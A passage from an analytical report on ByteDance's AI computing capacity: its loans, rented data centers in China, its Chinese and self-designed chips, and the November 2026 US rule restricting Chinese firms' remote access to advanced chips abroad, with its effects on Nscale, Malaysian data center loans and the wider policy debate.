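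ByteDance is also borrowing more. In September 2026 banks agreed to lend it $29.6 billion for three years, with an option to extend to five, though the parties had not yet signed. ByteDance first sought $20 billion, and lenders offered more than $30 billion. It would pay 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate, compared with 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. On the full amount, the lower rate would save about $50 million a year. The loan's stated use is general corporate purposes, so it can't simply be added to the AI budget, although Dina expects much of it to go to data centers.

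### Rented data centers and the plans for Ulanqab

Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 facilities, identified tenants where it could, and estimated the total at over 24 gigawatts (GW), compared with 56 GW expected in the US by the end of 2026. The Chinese total counts delivered buildings and leaves out about 20 GW with scheduled completion dates and another 30 GW of announced projects. Everlyn and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of it, or just under 5 GW, to ByteDance. This is the most detailed public estimate, but SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, and outsiders can't check the tenant assignments without paying.

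Renting data centers lets ByteDance expand quickly without paying for construction up front. It also makes the company hard to track, because many of its landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data center landlords listed in the US, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 to September 2026, so their filings leave out most of the business.

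Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap wind power, could become ByteDance's largest base. 鞭牛士Bianews' *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026) cites a September 2026 South China Morning Post report that the company was in talks with local providers to add 5 to 6 GW there. If agreed, the plan would more than double ByteDance's present capacity in China. The Bianews article also mentions a 500-megawatt (MW) agreement with VNET and a $614 million AI data center that ByteDance is building for itself near Datong, in Shanxi province.

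Data centers are going up quickly in Ulanqab. In September SemiAnalysis visited Galaxy, a campus there planned for 800 MW. The energy company Envision had finished the first 120 MW within a year, at a fifth of US costs. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) write in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that Envision is building the whole campus for two internet giants, which they do not name. ByteDance is an obvious candidate, but they do not confirm it. Reaching 5 to 6 GW would take six or seven more campuses of Galaxy's size.

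### Why gigawatts are not computing power

A data center's power capacity limits the equipment it can run. The AI computing it provides also depends on whether it holds AI chips, how full it is and how good the chips are. Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows how poorly power capacity can indicate AI computing capacity. The campus has no known connection to ByteDance, but the research group Epoch AI has studied it closely.

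Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units at each building. From these they estimated how much heat the units could remove, and then how much power the servers inside could draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW in total. Three of these appeared to be running, and one image showed colored ghosting from moving fans.

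Cottier and Bye could not tell from the images which chips were inside, so they inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. One reason for the gap is that a 910C does about three quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times the work of an H100.

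Even at a single site, computing capacity can grow more slowly than power. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI expects the campus's power capacity to grow 63%, from 216 MW in December 2026 to 351 MW in early 2028, while its computing capacity grows only 36%. Epoch AI also assumes that the racks are about 76% full, so part of each building's capacity is unused.

ByteDance's power capacity is a poor guide to how many AI chips it has. At Horinger's ratio of about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt in use, 4.8 GW would give ByteDance about 2.3 million. Yet Huawei had sold only about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips to all its customers by March 2026, equivalent to at most 1.15 million H100s even if all of them were 910Cs. Much of ByteDance's capacity must therefore run ordinary servers for Douyin and its other apps, or stand partly empty. The 10,000 H200s that reached ByteDance in August have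 about an eighth of Horinger's computing power.

### Chinese chips

With so few H200s arriving, ByteDance has to buy more from Chinese makers, which are also short of chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei postponed the global rollout of its AI chips in September 2026 because demand in China exceeded supply. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that together these differences produce a roughly 25-fold gap in total computing power. Much of the problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

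Press reports in September 2024 said ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips from Huawei that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July. An order placed with Huawei, like a US license, is therefore not proof of delivery. Huawei and Cambricon, the other leading Chinese AI chip maker, do not publish their sales to ByteDance.

ByteDance has also turned to smaller suppliers. It bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Shanghai-based Iluvatar CoreX at a favorable price and was in talks with other makers, two people familiar with the matter told Liu (2026). Analysts named Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame as other possible suppliers for its cloud. Buying from several makers limits the disruption if one fails to deliver, but engineers have to adapt their software to each type of chip.

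In December 2026, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reported that ByteDance's research team, Seed, had completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The report is significant because Chinese chips are harder to use for training than for inference. In training, thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. ByteDance described the work as preparation for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors.

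The report doesn't say who made the chips or how many were used, and it covers Seed-OSS, not the Doubao models that Volcano Engine sells. It shows that ByteDance can complete a full pre-training run without Nvidia chips. It is still unclear whether ByteDance can train its best models that way at a reasonable cost.

### ByteDance's own chip and the US foundry rule

ByteDance is also designing chips, which would make it less dependent on both Nvidia and Huawei. Dina mentions custom designs based on Arm and RISC-V, two families of processor instructions, along with inference chips from Qualcomm. ByteDance has no chip factories, so another company would have to make the chips it designs. Press reports in 2024 named Taiwan's TSMC as the likely manufacturer of a ByteDance AI chip. Reports in February 2026 said ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung over an inference chip and wanted at least 100,000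 of them that year. ByteDance called the information inaccurate.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes it harder to produce chips abroad. US controls apply to foreign foundries because those foundries rely on American technology. A foundry that receives an advanced design from a company the US has not approved or authorized must presume that the chip is a restricted data center processor, even if its performance falls below the limits. Unless the foundry overcomes that presumption, it needs a US license to send the finished chips to China.

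Foundries have had several ways to overcome it. Under the rules of January 2025, for example, they could show that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The new rule narrows the options, and which ones remain depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, so moving the design work to a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore, would probably not help. Even a modest inference chip could be held up if the foundry had no accepted way to prove the chip's limited capability.

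ByteDance could instead have a Chinese foundry make the chip. It would then compete for scarce advanced production capacity and memory with Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers it already buys from.

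## Filings, loan reports and US rules on its computing abroad

ByteDance rents computing on Nvidia's best chips in data centers abroad because US law doesn't let it buy them for use in China. This was legal for years because the export controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires data centers anywhere in the world to have a license to supply a Chinese company with more computing than about 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips provide.

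Outsiders know a little more about ByteDance's rented chips abroad than about its chips in China, because cloud companies that want to sell shares or borrow money have to tell investors and banks about their customers. The evidence still doesn't show how much of the rented computing serves Volcano Engine or BytePlus.

### How renting worked under the old rules

In this arrangement, a cloud company with no Chinese parent buys the chips, installs and keeps them outside China, and rents them to a ByteDance subsidiary. ByteDance's engineers then connect over the internet, upload their code and data, run their jobs and download the results.

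Ownership mattered because the US had required a license since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was located. Some exporters doubted that the requirement still applied after the Trump administration dropped a broader chip rule in 2025. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't buy B200s without a US license, even for a data center in Norway, but a British company could buy the same chips for the same building and rent them to that subsidiary.

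Renting was legal because BIS didn't treat it as an export. The agency concluded in January 2009 that providing computing through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls therefore did not stop data centers from offering remote access before November 2026. BIS's new rule also gives the agency's view of the legal status of earlier deployments, a view Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". This matters to cloud companies because BIS could penalize past exports that it considers illegal.

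### Nscale, Aolani and Bridge

The best-documented case is Nscale, a London cloud company that plans to list its shares in the US. ByteDance rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips from it in Norway and accounted for nearly 75% of its 2025 sales, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Dina's *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026). Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, puts the share at 73% and identifies the customer as Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Nscale's filing for the listing does not mention ByteDance. A supporting document lists Spring as a significant customer, but an investor would have had to find out who owned Spring to connect it to ByteDance.

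The Norwegian site's 2,304 B200s have about as much computing power as 5,800 H100s, and more than half as much as the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance reportedly received in China in August 2026. Nscale also serves ByteDance from Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

Evidence for the Malaysian cases comes mainly from reports about loans. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that does business with ByteDance, was seeking $480 million. Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, was seeking $6.6 billion for Malaysian facilities that ByteDance and other clients use. Neither amount shows how many chips ByteDance would get. Bridge's loan would pay for shared data centers, and its size doesn't show who owns the chips inside them.

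These cases are probably a small part of the total. In September, Everlyn and colleagues forecast that the data center capacity China's largest internet and cloud companies lease abroad would double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That implies about 2 GW in 2026, less than half of what ByteDance alone uses in China. The new rule has since made such leases harder to sign. The forecast leaves out hundreds of thousands of GPUs that these companies rent from Western clouds. Nscale's Norwegian chips would be about 1% of even 200,000 such GPUs.

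It is unclear what ByteDance runs on these chips, and their location is only a weak clue. Training can run far from users because nobody is waiting for an answer, so Norway would suit it. Inference and TikTok's video recommendations work better near users, and Malaysia is close to TikTok's large audience in Southeast Asia. But ByteDance could run any of these jobs in either place and could switch between them from week to week.

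### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data center that gives a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing. It applies worldwide and also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Spring's registration in Singapore makes no difference, because this part of the rule, like the part on foundries, depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

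The license requirement continues after the sale, so a data center that buys chips for other customers needs a license if it later starts renting them to ByteDance. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, BIS presumes that a supplier knew about the forbidden use if a foreign data center will not or cannot say who owns it. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

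A separate license requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up somewhere the US forbids. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only shipments to the five countries, so an American cloud company could bring chips into Malaysia without a license but would still need one to rent a large number of them to ByteDance.

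New shipments have needed licenses since November 19, except for some that were already on their way. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from that date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Some news outlets mistook the end of this period for the rule's start date. For example, Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule takes effect in 90 days.

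BIS says that existing data centers without a license after the deadline will "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions could limit their supply of new chips, which a growing cloud company needs. Faisal reports that Nscale will have to apply for a license if it wants to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland.

### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips that serve Chinese customers. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so each chip counts as

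4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP,

and the threshold equals

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips.

Nscale's 2,304 chips in Norway total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit. B200s usually come in servers of eight, so 42 servers are enough to exceed the limit. Those servers draw about 0.6 MW, while the first completed part of the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia can supply 120 MW. Any data center that uses Nvidia's newest chips and is built mainly for ByteDance's AI work would therefore need a license.

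BIS adds linked data centers together, so splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily keep them below the threshold. Seven buildings with 330 B200s each would fall below it individually, but would be counted together if they were linked. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

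Truly separate sites could stay below the limit, and they would be more useful for inference than for training. A data center can answer requests with only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, so small sites can work independently. Unlinked sites can't pool their chips for a large training run. The rule is therefore likely to restrict ByteDance's training abroad more than its inference. BIS could still change the threshold or how it adds up sites, because the rule is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027.

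### The exception for recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exception is important to ByteDance because TikTok, its best-known foreign product, depends on such a system. If ByteDance uses its rented chips abroad mostly for recommendations, the rule may disrupt the company much less than one would expect from the number of chips.

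Compliance with the exception is hard to check because a B200 that ranks videos in the evening can train a language model overnight, and ByteDance already moves idle servers between such jobs. A cloud company usually knows who its tenant is but not what each program does. To rely on the exception, it would have to trust ByteDance's description of the work or find a way to monitor it. Volcano Engine's main AI products clearly fall outside the exception, since language models and the Seedance video model generate content rather than recommend it.

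### Stalled loans

Banks reacted before BIS announced any license decision. On November 18 Bloomberg reported that Aolani's $480 million loan had frozen and that five lenders were discussing whether to pull out. A week later it reported that some lenders had held back from Bridge's $6.6 billion loan while they looked into the risks. Citigroup and JPMorgan had added a clause to that loan making Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls, and the lenders could potentially declare a default if Bridge did not comply. Faisal, who summarizes both reports, counts four delayed loans worth $7.8 billion, about 90% of it for Aolani and Bridge. Bloomberg had not reported any cancellations by November 25.

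Lenders are nervous because a data center operator would still have to pay interest, construction costs and charges for reserved electricity if its main customer had to leave, as the lawyer Manoj Purush explained to Reuters in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). He said lenders may ask to see a US license before releasing money for chips. Loan bankers in Singapore expected delays of six to twelve months for chip financing in Southeast Asia.

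The delays have also affected projects with no reported Chinese customer. Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company that Nvidia, Nokia and the telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison are developing, agreed to a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but has not drawn on it. Its banks want to know whether Zankore can legally bring the chips into Indonesia and rent them out. In South Korea, which is not one of the five named countries, lenders are asking whether the California company PaleBlueDot needs a license to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu.

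Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion between January and December 2, 2026, 45% more than in 2025. But almost all of that period came before the rule, so the total is weak evidence of its effect. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected operators and lenders to stay cautious even if the US reversed the rule immediately.

### Did renting defeat the export controls?

Supporters of the rule say the US was blocking chip sales to China while letting Chinese companies use the same chips elsewhere. Representative Michael Lawler, whose bill to control remote access has passed the House, called the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made a similar argument in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce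 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Nscale case is strong evidence for their view, because ByteDance used more than 2,000 chips that it could not legally have bought, and models trained in Norway are just as useful in China.

Critics can answer that a rented chip is less dangerous than a sold one, because it stays outside China and the US can press the cloud company to cut off access, as the February deadline shows. The US could not cut off access to a chip in a Chinese data center this way. This is a good argument about inference, which stops when access stops, but it is weaker for training, because ByteDance keeps any model it has already trained.

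The US has also approved much larger sales to China itself. An H200 counts as about 15,800 TPP, so the new threshold equals roughly 760 of them. BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Beijing Bytedance by May 2026. If those were H200s, the approved sale was about 100 times the amount that now requires a license when ByteDance rents it. The administration could reply that the H200 is older and weaker than the B200, and that it can also review rentals case by case. Moolenaar says America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to China.

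Zankore's stalled loan shows that the rule is already hurting partner countries. Supporters of the rule can point to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. That is a reason to check shipments to these countries, but the delays also hurt companies with no Chinese customers. How much harm the rule does there will depend largely on how quickly BIS issues licenses.

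American companies are less certain to lose sales. If ByteDance has to stop renting, other customers may take the chips, and Nvidia would sell about as many as before. Nscale seems well placed to replace ByteDance as a customer because it has signed deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. But Morales writes that the ByteDance contract helped Nscale win those deals, so ByteDance's rent also helped a young company build capacity for American customers. Smaller cloud companies in Malaysia may find it harder to attract customers like Anthropic and Microsoft.

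Critics also warn that the rule will push China toward its own chips. ByteDance has a reason to buy more of them if it can't rent Nvidia's, and its orders would help Chinese chipmakers pay for new factories and better software. Supporters can reply that Beijing was already pressing companies to buy domestic chips, and that ByteDance had raised the share of its budget for those chips months before the rule. Chinese makers can't meet existing demand, so more orders won't quickly produce more chips. Over several years the critics' argument is stronger, because steady demand makes it safer to invest in new production.

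Chinese chips are even less of a ready substitute abroad than in China, because Huawei has postponed its overseas rollout to supply customers at home. If BIS refuses the licenses, ByteDance will have to move some of its AI work back to China or spread it across small, separate sites that stay below the threshold.
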